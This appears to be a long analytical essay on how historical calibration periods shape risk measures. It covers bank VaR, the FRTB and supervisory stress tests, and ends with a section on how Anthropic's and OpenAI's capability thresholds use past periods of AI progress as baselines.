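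The 2020 crash severely tested banks' daily VaR but put much less strain on their capital, which was ample. On the days when losses exceeded VaR, the nine banks' existing positions lost about $6.3 billion in total. The total requirement for all the US banks under the rule was about $37 billion, based on the $3.3 billion that regulators waived, which was 9% of it. The largest banks also earned more from new trades during the day than they lost on positions held overnight. Trading volumes rose in March 2020, whereas in 2008 they had dried up and banks suffered large trading losses.

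### How VaR models met later shocks

Basel 2.5 kept ordinary VaR, so exceedances since 2020 show how well banks' forecasts from recent data have worked. Abboud and colleagues defended the models' performance in the crash. They built a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds, and counted the exceedances that several standard models would have had in the first quarter of 2020. A GARCH model, which reacts quickly to volatility, had six when updated daily, and historical simulation had nine. The banks averaged 6.3 on far more complicated portfolios, which seems respectable by comparison.

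They also suggest that markets had changed. The weight that the GARCH model gave to the latest surprise rose from 0.29 before the crash to 0.39 by late March, so a model fitted to earlier data would have reacted too weakly. This evidence is thin because the two estimates have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.11. The comparison also shows only that banks' models did no worse than other models that learn from recent prices. If all such models fail at once, the method they share is at fault as well as the unusual market.

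*Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), which uses data from individual trading desks, is less favourable to the banks. Exceedances in the previous ten business days helped predict further ones, as did the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility. Neither should have helped if the models had made full use of the available information. The link between past and further exceedances grew stronger during the crisis. Exceedances had clustered in the same way in 2007–08.

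Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* tracks exceedances at about three dozen US banks. Together, the banks had at most seven in any quarter from mid-2020 to the third quarter of 2021, then between 10 and 30 a quarter from late 2021 to early 2023. The count later fell, then rose to 15 in the last quarter of 2024.

The article concludes that some of the models performed poorly during the turbulence. The results for the group as a whole are less alarming. With 35 banks and 63 trading days in a quarter, accurate 99% VaRs should produce about 22 exceedances. The peak of 30, in the second quarter of 2022, is only moderately above 22, while seven is far below it. Banks' VaRs were too high in the quiet quarters, as they had been before 2007. However, the 30 exceedances occurred at just 14 banks, so some models did much worse than the total suggests.

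Another shock came in April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. US banks' exceedances reached their highest level in several years that quarter, and the banks lost $631 million on the days they occurred, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more in market-risk capital. As in 2020, the turbulence also brought banks more business, and the largest US banks may have made record trading profits that quarter.

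### From stressed VaR to stressed expected shortfall

The Basel Committee designed a fuller replacement, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), and revised it in 2019. Banks that use their own models under the FRTB calculate expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, with data from the most stressful year for their current portfolio. Ordinary VaR remains as a backtesting tool but is no longer part of the capital calculation. The main formula is

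Cₜ = max( IMCCₜ₋₁ + SESₜ₋₁ , m × IMCC_avg + SES_avg )

IMCC is the charge for risk factors that the bank can model, and SES is the charge for those it can't. Risk factors are the prices and rates that determine what the bank's positions are worth. The averages again cover 60 days, and the multiplier m starts at 1.5 and rises to 2 as exceedances accumulate.

If losses follow a normal distribution, expected shortfall at 97.5% (2.34 standard deviations) is almost the same as VaR at 99% (2.33). The two differ when extreme losses are more common or larger than a normal distribution implies. In the earlier example, with normal losses and a stressed figure of $30 million, the charge for modelled risks would be $45 million in both the calm year and the crisis, or $60 million with the full backtesting penalty. Banks add more for assets that take longer than ten days to sell, for defaults and for risks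 they can't model.

Abboud and colleagues expect this design to make capital requirements less likely to spike in a crisis, because the window is always stressed. Requirements could still rise if the new crisis is worse for a bank's portfolio than the old one. Backtesting could also raise them, and a trading desk with too many exceedances can lose permission to use its model. The FRTB lets supervisors relax both penalties in exceptional conditions, as they did in 2020.

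The FRTB also changes how banks treat risks with little price data. A bank may model a risk factor only if it can find enough real prices for it, such as 24 over the past year with at least four in every 90-day period. Otherwise it must hold capital against the loss in a stress scenario at least as severe as the calibration for modelled risks. Under Basel 2.5, a bank with few prices could often use a proxy without holding extra capital, but under the FRTB missing data usually raises the capital it must hold.

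Some risk factors trade often today but have no prices from the stress year. For these, a bank first calculates stressed expected shortfall with a smaller set of factors that have long histories, and then scales it up:

ES = ES(smaller set, stress year) × ES(full set, now) / ES(smaller set, now)

If the smaller set of risk factors gives $24 million in the stress year and $8 million now, and the full set gives $10 million now, the bank uses 24 × 10/8 = $30 million. The ratio (here 10/8) can't be less than 1. This is a sensible way to fill the gap, but it assumes the newer factors add the same proportion of risk in a crisis as today. If today is calm, part of the estimate still comes from a calm period.

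### Where the new rules stand in late 2026

Major jurisdictions have been slow to adopt the FRTB. US regulators proposed a version in 2023, met strong opposition and issued a new proposal in March 2026 (the law firm Debevoise, 2026). Under the new proposal, banks would by default use a standardised approach, in which regulators set the formulas and risk weights. They could use their own models only with supervisors' approval for each trading desk, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). The Federal Reserve had not adopted final rules by 1 December, when its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026).

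The EU has postponed the FRTB's capital requirements to 1 January 2027, and banks must apply the existing market-risk rules until then (A&O Shearman, 2025). On 4 June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary changes for the first three years, including a multiplier that banks can use to cancel out increases in their capital requirements (MLex, *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, which could be extended by another three. The Commission was still working on its final reforms in early December (Wilkes, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026).

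British regulators plan to introduce their wider package of bank rules in January 2027 but have delayed the FRTB's internal-model rules until January 2028, according to ActiveViam's *The Basel endgame*.

Even then, few banks may use those models. BMO and UBS, which are already subject to the FRTB, both chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect the latest reforms to persuade only a few more banks to use their own models, and only for a limited number of desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). Under the standardised approach, a bank doesn't choose a stress year. Regulators set the risk weights, so they must judge which past periods are severe enough to base them on.

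## How well did regulators design their stress scenarios?

Regulators' stress scenarios before 2008 were usually milder than the crises that followed, and some later ones tested for the wrong danger. A stress scenario is a hypothetical series of bad events, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, used to test whether a bank would survive. Designers don't have to copy a past year of market data, so their scenarios could have covered what VaR and stressed VaR left out. But regulators and banks still judged whether a scenario was plausible by looking at past events.

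### How a supervisory stress test works

*Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) divides any stress test into four parts: the exposures being tested, the scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a measure of the outcome. A regulator that uses the test to set capital also needs a pass mark.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 test of 32 large banks is a typical example. In its scenario, US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed's models estimate, for instance, how many mortgage borrowers would default if unemployment rose and house prices fell by that much.

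Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $13 billion of capital. During the scenario it earns $5 billion and loses $9 billion on loans and trading, so its capital falls to $9 billion, or 9% of risk-weighted assets. That is above the 4.5% minimum, so the bank passes.

In the United States, the size of the fall also matters because the Federal Reserve (2025) uses the results to set each large bank's capital requirement. It adds a "stress capital buffer" to the 4.5% minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. The bank in the example loses four percentage points. If it plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends, its buffer is 4.5% and its total requirement is 9%, before the surcharge for the very largest banks. A milder scenario would lower the requirement.

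### Scenarios that were too mild

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran many stress tests before 2008 and found little to worry about. An IMF report of 19 August 2008, which Borio and colleagues quote, cited stress tests as evidence that Iceland's banking system was resilient. Iceland's three main banks collapsed that October.

To find out whether better use of history would have helped, Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, ran simple stress tests on the eve of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, going back to 1974. They used a model in which growth in national output depends on its own recent past and a random shock:

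gₜ = a + b·gₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here g is growth, a and b are fitted coefficients, and e is the part of growth that the model did not predict. For some countries they added a second lag. They fitted the model separately for each crisis, using only that country's data up to the crisis. Their stress scenario was the model's largest negative error in all of that data. They applied it one year before the crisis and compared the resulting fall in growth with the actual fall.

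| Crises | Number | Share in which the scenario was milder than the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Began before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| Followed three years of growth above 2% | 29 | 83% |
| Followed three years of growth below 2% | 14 | 36% |

Scenarios drawn from the historical record did worst after good years. Part of the gap between these scenarios and what happened is arithmetic, since an economy growing at 4% has further to fall than one growing at 1%. But borrowers who took out loans in the good years go through the whole fall, so the larger drop is still a problem for banks. Several countries hit in 2007 and 2008 had earlier banking crises in their data, but even a scenario based on the worst shock on record wasn't severe enough.

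The sample contains only crises, so it can't show how often the same scenarios would have been harsh enough for an ordinary recession, or how often they would have raised a false alarm. It does show that the worst past event is a poor upper limit for the events stress tests are meant to prepare for.

Regulators can offset some of this through how they express a scenario. A scenario that always adds four points to unemployment is mildest when unemployment starts low, but one that always takes unemployment to 10% is harsher after a calm period, because unemployment starts lower and has further to rise.

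Alfaro and Drehmann also checked whether the fitted relationship held once the crisis came. It broke down at around the time of 28 of the 43 crises, including ten of the 11 that began in 2007 or 2008. They looked for breaks in several overlapping periods and accepted a 10% chance of error, so some of the 28, but not most, are probably flukes. A regulator can therefore choose a harsh enough scenario and still underestimate the losses, because the model used to estimate losses from the scenario was fitted to quieter times.

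Before the crisis, risk managers often assumed that bonds backed by pools of loans would behave like corporate bonds with the same credit rating, as UBS had done with its mortgage securities. Borio and colleagues tested that assumption with a scenario starting in February 2007. They gave each rating the highest default rate ever recorded for corporate bonds, essentially that of the Great Depression, and cut the prices of the surviving bonds by three times their worst annual loss since 1990. For every rating except AAA, even this extreme scenario was milder than what happened, because it was based on corporate bonds rather than bonds backed by pools of loans.

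Most of these tests also assumed that a recession comes first and damages the banks. But in Alfaro and Drehmann's sample, just over half of the crises followed a weak or unstable economy. In the four countries whose crises began in 2007, growth stayed around 2.5% until six months after the crisis started. Borio and colleagues conclude that a fragile banking system can break down after a shock of ordinary size. They add that banks look strongest just before this happens, because profits and asset prices are high and few borrowers are defaulting, so the test starts from figures that make banks look safer than they are.

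More imagination might not have been enough either. Before August 2007, the gap between two short-term interest rates that measures banks' trust in one another had stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points. In the crisis it rose above 3 points. According to both papers, probably no one would have taken a scenario with a gap that large seriously beforehand. Regulators ask for scenarios that are "severe yet plausible", but after a long calm, severe scenarios tend to seem implausible.

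### Frozen parameters: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American home loans, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of these loans by mid-2008. From 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to set part of their capital requirement. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes this as the only earlier American attempt to tie capital to such a test, and as a spectacular failure. Both companies comfortably met the test's requirement in every quarter until the government took them over in September 2008. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

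Congress told OFHEO to base its stress scenario on the worst losses on loans made over at least two years in a group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the country's population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then assumed that national house prices would follow that region's path from 1984 to 1993, which included an 11% fall from peak to trough. From late 2006, national house prices fell by almost 18%, more than OFHEO had assumed, although applying a regional slump to the whole country must have seemed cautious.

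The timing of the fall in house prices was arguably a worse mistake than its size. In OFHEO's scenario, prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before falling. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so new loans faced no fall in prices during their riskiest period.

OFHEO also never updated its loss model, which it had estimated from loans made between 1979 and 1997. In the original data, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90% of the home's price was about four times as likely to default as one who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in recent data was 16. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the old model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, while the true figure was between 2% and 2.5%.

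They then rebuilt the test for 30-year fixed-rate loans, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business, and corrected its faults one at a time. The table shows when each version would first have required more capital than the legal minimum of 0.45% for loan guarantees.

| Loss model | With OFHEO's house-price scenario | With the actual fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
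| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Early 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added data such as credit scores and local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

Updating the model would have given as much extra warning as knowing in advance how far house prices would fall, and only updating was possible at the time. Frame and colleagues therefore criticize the frozen model more than the scenario, since a test harsh enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it was worth. The extra data in the last row benefit from hindsight, but re-estimating the same equation every quarter would have required no foresight.

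Even the best version implies that in 2004 or 2005 the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. This is because the test covered only loans already on the books, whereas more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative. That was true, but leaving them out amounted to assuming that the companies would stop lending just as lending became most dangerous.

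### The wrong direction: Silicon Valley Bank

Between March 2022 and March 2023 the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 4.5%. In the severe scenarios it set for banks in 2022 and 2023, interest rates stayed low or fell, as they had in the recessions that began in 2001, 2007 and 2020. When rates fall, the bonds a bank already owns gain value, so the scenarios gave banks a gain on bonds that were actually losing value.

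Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds. By the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books, and its shareholders' equity was only about $16 billion. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on other bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

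Silicon Valley Bank never took the Fed's stress test, so the test's scenarios were not to blame for its failure. Congress originally required stress tests for banks with more than $50 billion of assets. It raised that threshold in 2018, and the Fed now tests banks with $100 billion or more. Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. Under the Fed's phase-in rules, its first supervisory test would have come in 2024.

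If the bank had taken the test, it might well have passed, because both the scenario and the measure of capital were flawed. A scenario with falling rates would have made its bonds look safer. Even one with rising rates could have missed the problem, because the rules let a bank of its size leave most unrealised losses on bonds out of its regulatory capital. Those losses would have shown up there only once the bank had to sell the bonds, which depended on how quickly depositors withdrew their money.

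A single scenario can move interest rates in only one direction, so it will always favor some banks. For stressed VaR, the Basel Committee had suggested applying each past price move in both directions. The Fed moved toward this approach in 2024 with exploratory scenarios, some with rising inflation and interest rates, but it did not use the results to set capital requirements.

### Missing feedback: British pension funds

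Many British pension funds borrowed money to buy gilts (British government bonds) as part of a strategy called liability-driven investment. When interest rates rise, a fund needs less money today to pay pensions due decades from now, but its long-dated gilts also lose value, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Borrowing let a fund hold enough gilts to get this offset and still keep money in shares.

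The danger came from borrowing. Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts that lose about 20% of their value when yields rise by one percentage point. A one-point rise costs the fund about £60 million, a heavy loss but one it can survive, while a rise of about 1.7 points wipes out its £100 million. Well before that point, its lenders will demand more collateral, and if the fund can't find any quickly, it has to sell gilts.

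In 2018 the Bank of England examined whether pension funds and other investors could meet such demands after a sudden one-point rise in interest rates. In late September 2022, after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, yields on 30-year gilts rose by well over a percentage point within days. The four-day rise was more than twice as large as any other since at least 2000. The Bank's one-point shock was too small even though it exceeded anything in the recent record.

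The funds' own selling caused part of the difference. They sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed yields higher and brought further demands for collateral. A test that examines one fund at a time will miss this, because each fund can assume it will find a buyer. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of gilts over two and a half weeks from 28 September to stop the spiral. In 2023 it recommended that these funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

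Higher yields improved most pension schemes' long-term finances. The schemes were short of cash, not assets, so a test of whether they could pay pensions in 2050 would not have revealed the problem.

Regulators have long known about this gap. Haldane proposed in 2009 that they run stress tests in rounds, so that the asset sales and cash hoarding from one round would become part of the stress in the next. Borio and colleagues agreed that tests should include such reactions, but considered them extremely hard to model because they depend on how people behave when frightened. By 2012 the best models could trace losses between banks through the loans connecting them, but could do little more.

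### Weak incentives inside banks

Haldane also described a seminar that the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority held with banks a few years before the crisis. The officials asked which stresses the banks routinely tested, and the tests they described were very mild. The officials wondered whether the bankers had forgotten past disasters or found the links between firms too difficult to model. One banker gave a simpler explanation, which was that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe test. In a shock that bad, the staff would lose their bonuses and probably their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

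This is one person's recollection of one meeting, and Haldane told it after the rescues had proved the banker right. But he also reported that when the authorities later asked banks to work out the effect of a severe recession, some replied that it would take months, because they ran such an exercise only once a year for their regulator. A bank that needs months to run a test can't be using it to manage its risks, and Haldane concluded that banks used stress tests to manage their regulators.

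More data would not have fixed this problem, which is a reason for regulators to set the scenario themselves. Haldane recommended that, although he admitted that regulators are prone to disaster myopia too. OFHEO had set the scenario itself, but it had its own reasons to avoid a harsh one. It depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the companies it supervised were among the most powerful lobbyists in Washington.

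### Early warning or crisis tool?

Some critics think this record makes official stress tests harmful. Kevin Dowd, a British economist, argued in *No Stress* (2015) that the Bank of England's tests missed obvious dangers and made weak banks look strong. He objected that the tests set low pass marks, relied on a single scenario and used risk-weighted assets, which let a bank appear well funded by holding assets that the rules treat as safe.

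Borio and colleagues share much of this pessimism about calm periods. They knew of no system-wide stress test that had identified the growing danger before the crisis, and they thought the reassuring results had made matters worse. But they considered stress tests quite effective once a crisis has begun, because the sources of trouble are then visible and officials know what to put in the scenario. Banks' starting positions are also already weak, and people are frightened enough to take bad results seriously.

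The main evidence for this view is the test that the US government ran in early 2009 on the 19 largest American banks. It found that ten of them needed about $75 billion of extra capital in total. Frame and colleagues report that investors widely saw the results as credible and became less uncertain about the banks. The scenario was not especially severe. It assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, below the actual average of 9.3%. The government could publish bad results because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that fell short and couldn't raise the money from investors. Frame and colleagues attribute the investors' response to this promise.

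The success of 2009 is therefore weak support for annual tests in good years, when there is no such promise and no obvious place to look. Dowd's criticism applies best to those tests, especially to how officials present a pass, but it is less persuasive as a case for abandoning them. An annual test forces banks to collect data that supervisors will need in a crisis, and Borio and colleagues add that it gives economists, risk managers and loan officers common terms for discussing what could go wrong. It can also require more capital than the last crisis would suggest. In the Fed's 2026 scenario, house prices fall 30%, far more than the 18% fall that broke Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

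### Should banks see the test in advance?

For years the Federal Reserve did not publish important details of its loss models. Banks complained that they couldn't predict or challenge the results, which determined how much capital they had to hold. In December 2024 industry groups sued. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that they argued the Fed should have to seek public comment on its scenarios. They also argued that its opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust capital requirements (Hintze, 2026).

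In April 2025, the Fed proposed averaging stress test results over two years. That October, it proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment. It adopted both sets of changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Under the new rules, the public can comment every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. Averaging begins in 2028 so that it will use only results from models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level (Bao, 2026, *Fed passes stress-test reform by six votes to one*, a Chinese news report).

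The banks have a fair case for openness. If an error in a secret model gives two similar banks buffers of 3% and 5%, the second bank has to hold more capital or lend less, and no outsider can find the mistake. Bank groups also argue that openness makes the tests more accurate and helps banks plan their capital.

The argument against disclosure is that a bank that knows the test can prepare for it instead of for a crisis. If the published model underestimates losses on one type of loan, every bank has a reason to make more of those loans. The Fed published its proposed 2026 scenarios in October 2025, which gave banks more than two months to adjust the year-end balance sheets it would test. The new rules also change the test's calendar, which could remove that opportunity if the balance-sheet date falls before the Fed publishes the scenarios.

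OFHEO's test is the best evidence on this question, because the law required that anyone with the data be able to reproduce it. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and its acting director told Congress that the model couldn't be a "black box". Frame and colleagues think this openness turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have let the two companies take risks that the model captured poorly. It also made updates slow and politically difficult, since each one required public comment and might anger the companies. However, OFHEO was an unusually weak regulator, and the Fed has written a new scenario every year, so the same openness wouldn't necessarily keep the Fed's models unchanged for seven years.

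Michael Barr, the Fed governor who cast the vote against the changes, believes the stress tests have already begun to stagnate. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment. Barr objected that this left capital requirements outdated and that public comment on the models would cause the tests to stagnate (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). The delay is meant to be temporary, but for a year the test had no effect on how much capital banks needed. That June, the banks' total capital fell by less in the test than in any year since the Fed reformed it in 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). This could mean that banks had become safer, or that the scenario or the models had become milder.

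Averaging results over two years further delays the test's response to new risk. If a bank takes on more risk and its test result rises from 3% to 5% and stays there, its buffer will rise to only 4% in the first year and reach 5% in the second. Barr warned in September 2025 that averaging would make the test less sensitive to emerging risks, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). Long calibration windows had made banks' VaR less sensitive in the same way.

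Publishing the models seems easier to defend than publishing the scenarios early. Outsiders can find errors in a model only if they can see it, whereas a scenario loses some of its value once banks have had time to prepare for it. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the Fed to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements and instead use it to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then change the scenario as often as they liked without rewriting a rule, but they would need another way to decide how much capital each bank should hold.

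## Which periods of AI history are written into today's thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI write specific years into their capability thresholds, mainly 2021, 2023 and 2024. They use these years mostly as a baseline for measuring change, whereas banks used their calibration windows to forecast change. The thresholds therefore tend to trigger early if progress was slow in the baseline period, and late if it was unusually fast. But the companies also need to forecast what their next models will do. In November 2026, Anthropic relied on such a forecast when it determined that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

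### The periods each company names

The table below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also includes two earlier wordings of Anthropic's threshold for AI research. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

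| Policy | What the threshold concerns | Past period or event used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | AI speeding up AI research | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | AI speeding up AI research | The pace expected without significant help from AI |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | AI speeding up AI research | The pace expected without such help, and the fastest extended pace observed without it |
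| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Novel chemical and biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023, and the consequences of COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Helping novices make known weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Assisting AI researchers | Those researchers' 2024 baseline |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | AI improving itself | The pace of progress in 2024 |

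Some thresholds don't depend on any period of AI history. A model reaches one of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself, however fast earlier models improved. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is less clear-cut because it covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but Anthropic doesn't say which tools or year to compare that help with.

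### What counts as a doubling

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either that models would improve twice as fast or that each researcher would get twice as much done. Progress may not double even if researchers work twice as fast, because they may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

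Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dropped the dates from its threshold. It compares the pace at which models improve with the pace the company would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to AI research.

It explained the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computing power it uses and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a 9× increase in "effective" scale. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81×, so a company progressing at double the normal rate would achieve 81× in a single year, not 18×.

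This test is hard to meet if AI speeds up only part of the work. If computing power still triples, the company has to make its algorithms 27 times as efficient in one year to reach 81×, an improvement that would normally take three years.

The threshold also depends heavily on the baseline. If normal growth were 5× a year, doubling the pace would mean 25× a year; if it were 9×, doubling would mean 81×. A company that achieved 50× would exceed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

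### Why the fastest period delays the alarm

In July 2026 Anthropic added a second comparison, with the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant contributions from AI. The pace now has to be double both rates, so the higher of the two sets the bar:

pace needed = 2 × max(expected pace without AI, fastest past pace without AI)

The table shows how this works for three invented companies, with progress in points a year on some index of ability.

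| Pace now | Expected pace without AI | Fastest past pace without AI | Bar under version 3.1 | Bar under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 8 (met) | 18 (not met) |
| 14 | 7 | 9 | 14 (met) | 18 (not met) |
| 20 | 7 | 9 | 14 (met) | 18 (met) |

A company that clears the bar must also find it plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the speed-up. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April Anthropic had asked only whether it could.

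Anthropic made the change because of cases like the first company in the table, whose progress is no faster than before but would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic decided that such cases shouldn't count, because other causes could keep slowing progress by about as much as AI speeds it up. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, but admitted that this had proved hard to put in testable form.

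The change makes sense for that purpose, but the July wording can miss a coming jump in progress. Suppose a chip shortage had caused the slowdown and then ended. If the expected pace without AI rose from 4 back to 9 points a year, and AI still multiplied it by the same factor, total progress would jump from 9 to about 20 points a year. Before the jump, the company would have met the threshold under the April wording but not under the July wording, because its total progress had appeared steady.

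An AI developer that switches to a more extreme period of progress gets a higher bar, so its safeguards come later. Stressed VaR has the opposite effect, since a more extreme year means more capital. The second company in the table has not met the threshold because its fastest progress without AI was 9 points a year. If that record had been 6 points, its bar would be 14 points and it would have met the threshold.

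Anthropic limits this effect by requiring that the fastest past progress be measured over at least three model generations, so that one lucky release can't set a bar that later progress never reaches. Suppose three generations of equal length improved at 6, 12 and 6 points a year, and the bar is twice the fastest past rate. If a single generation counted, the bar would be 24 points a year. Over all three, the average rate is 8, so the bar is 16.

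It is harder to decide which past progress happened without significant help from AI. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report on this question. The company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused its progress to speed up in 2025, but it believed that its models had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

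The result depends on how much of 2025's fast progress is attributed to AI. If AI played little part, that progress can become the baseline, which raises the threshold. If AI caused the speed-up, the same progress is evidence that the company is approaching the threshold. Banks had discretion over their stress year too, but a bank's supervisor has to approve its choice.

### OpenAI's comparison with 2024

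OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for AI that improves AI. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI requires stronger security once a model reaches High.

A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The "lagging indicator" is that OpenAI produces a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. It suggests this step would take four weeks at the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

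That may have been a fast period. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning were letting it release better models more often than ever. If a comparable step would have taken 40 weeks in a more ordinary year, a fivefold speed-up would mean eight weeks instead of four. Using the faster period as the baseline means the threshold is reached later, as it does under Anthropic's policy.

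A more serious objection is that the lagging indicator would trigger only after a great deal of progress. At five times the 2024 pace, a company makes 15 months' worth of 2024 progress in three months, and two and a half years' worth in six. It would also have made substantial progress while speeding up. If a normal year brings 9× growth, as in Anthropic's example, five years' worth multiplies to about 59,000×, compared with 81× for the two years' worth that a doubled pace would bring in one year.

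OpenAI's framework contains a partial answer. The company labels the indicator as lagging, and a model that meets the leading indicator reaches Critical without any waiting period. OpenAI also designed the High threshold as an earlier milestone, by which it wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so it has good reason to check first that a speed-up is lasting.

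The framework then relies heavily on the leading indicator, but it gives no test for recognising a superhuman research scientist. If OpenAI moved at three times its 2024 pace for two years, it would make six years' worth of progress without meeting the lagging indicator. If its agents were still worse than human scientists at some important part of the job, they might not meet the leading indicator either. The models would probably have reached High, but that threshold requires only better security.

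### Old tools and past disasters as baselines

For biological and chemical weapons, the companies measure how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (perhaps hundreds). Its example of "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

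An older baseline makes a new model's effect look larger. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 15% with the models of 2023, 30% with last year's best model and 35% with a new one. The new model adds 25 percentage points relative to 2021, 20 relative to 2023 and 5 relative to last year.

If a developer applied strong safeguards only after a gain of 20 points, it would apply them under either fixed baseline. With last year's model as the baseline, it could release a long series of models that each added five points and never reach its threshold. The old baseline also has a drawback, because most of the 25-point gain existed before the new model, and restricting that model alone would not remove it. Still, for a threshold meant to warn of danger, overstating what the new model adds is a safer error than missing a gradual increase.

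Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a past disaster as a benchmark. In April 2026 it covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May, Anthropic widened the threshold to cover weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It also made the test of ability more specific. A model must now be able to stand in for scarce experts, where before it only had to help a team significantly.

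Regulators make a stress test harder for banks to pass when they base its scenario on a worse disaster, but an AI developer that requires a potential harm to match a worse disaster narrows the set of dangers its threshold covers.

### Past models as a forecast

A calm record is more dangerous when a developer uses it to predict the next model. If its latest model is 12 points below a dangerous level of ability, and its models have gained 8 points a year, the developer will expect to have 18 months to prepare. If the pace doubles, it will have only nine months, and safeguards planned for the original date will be late even if the threshold is well worded.

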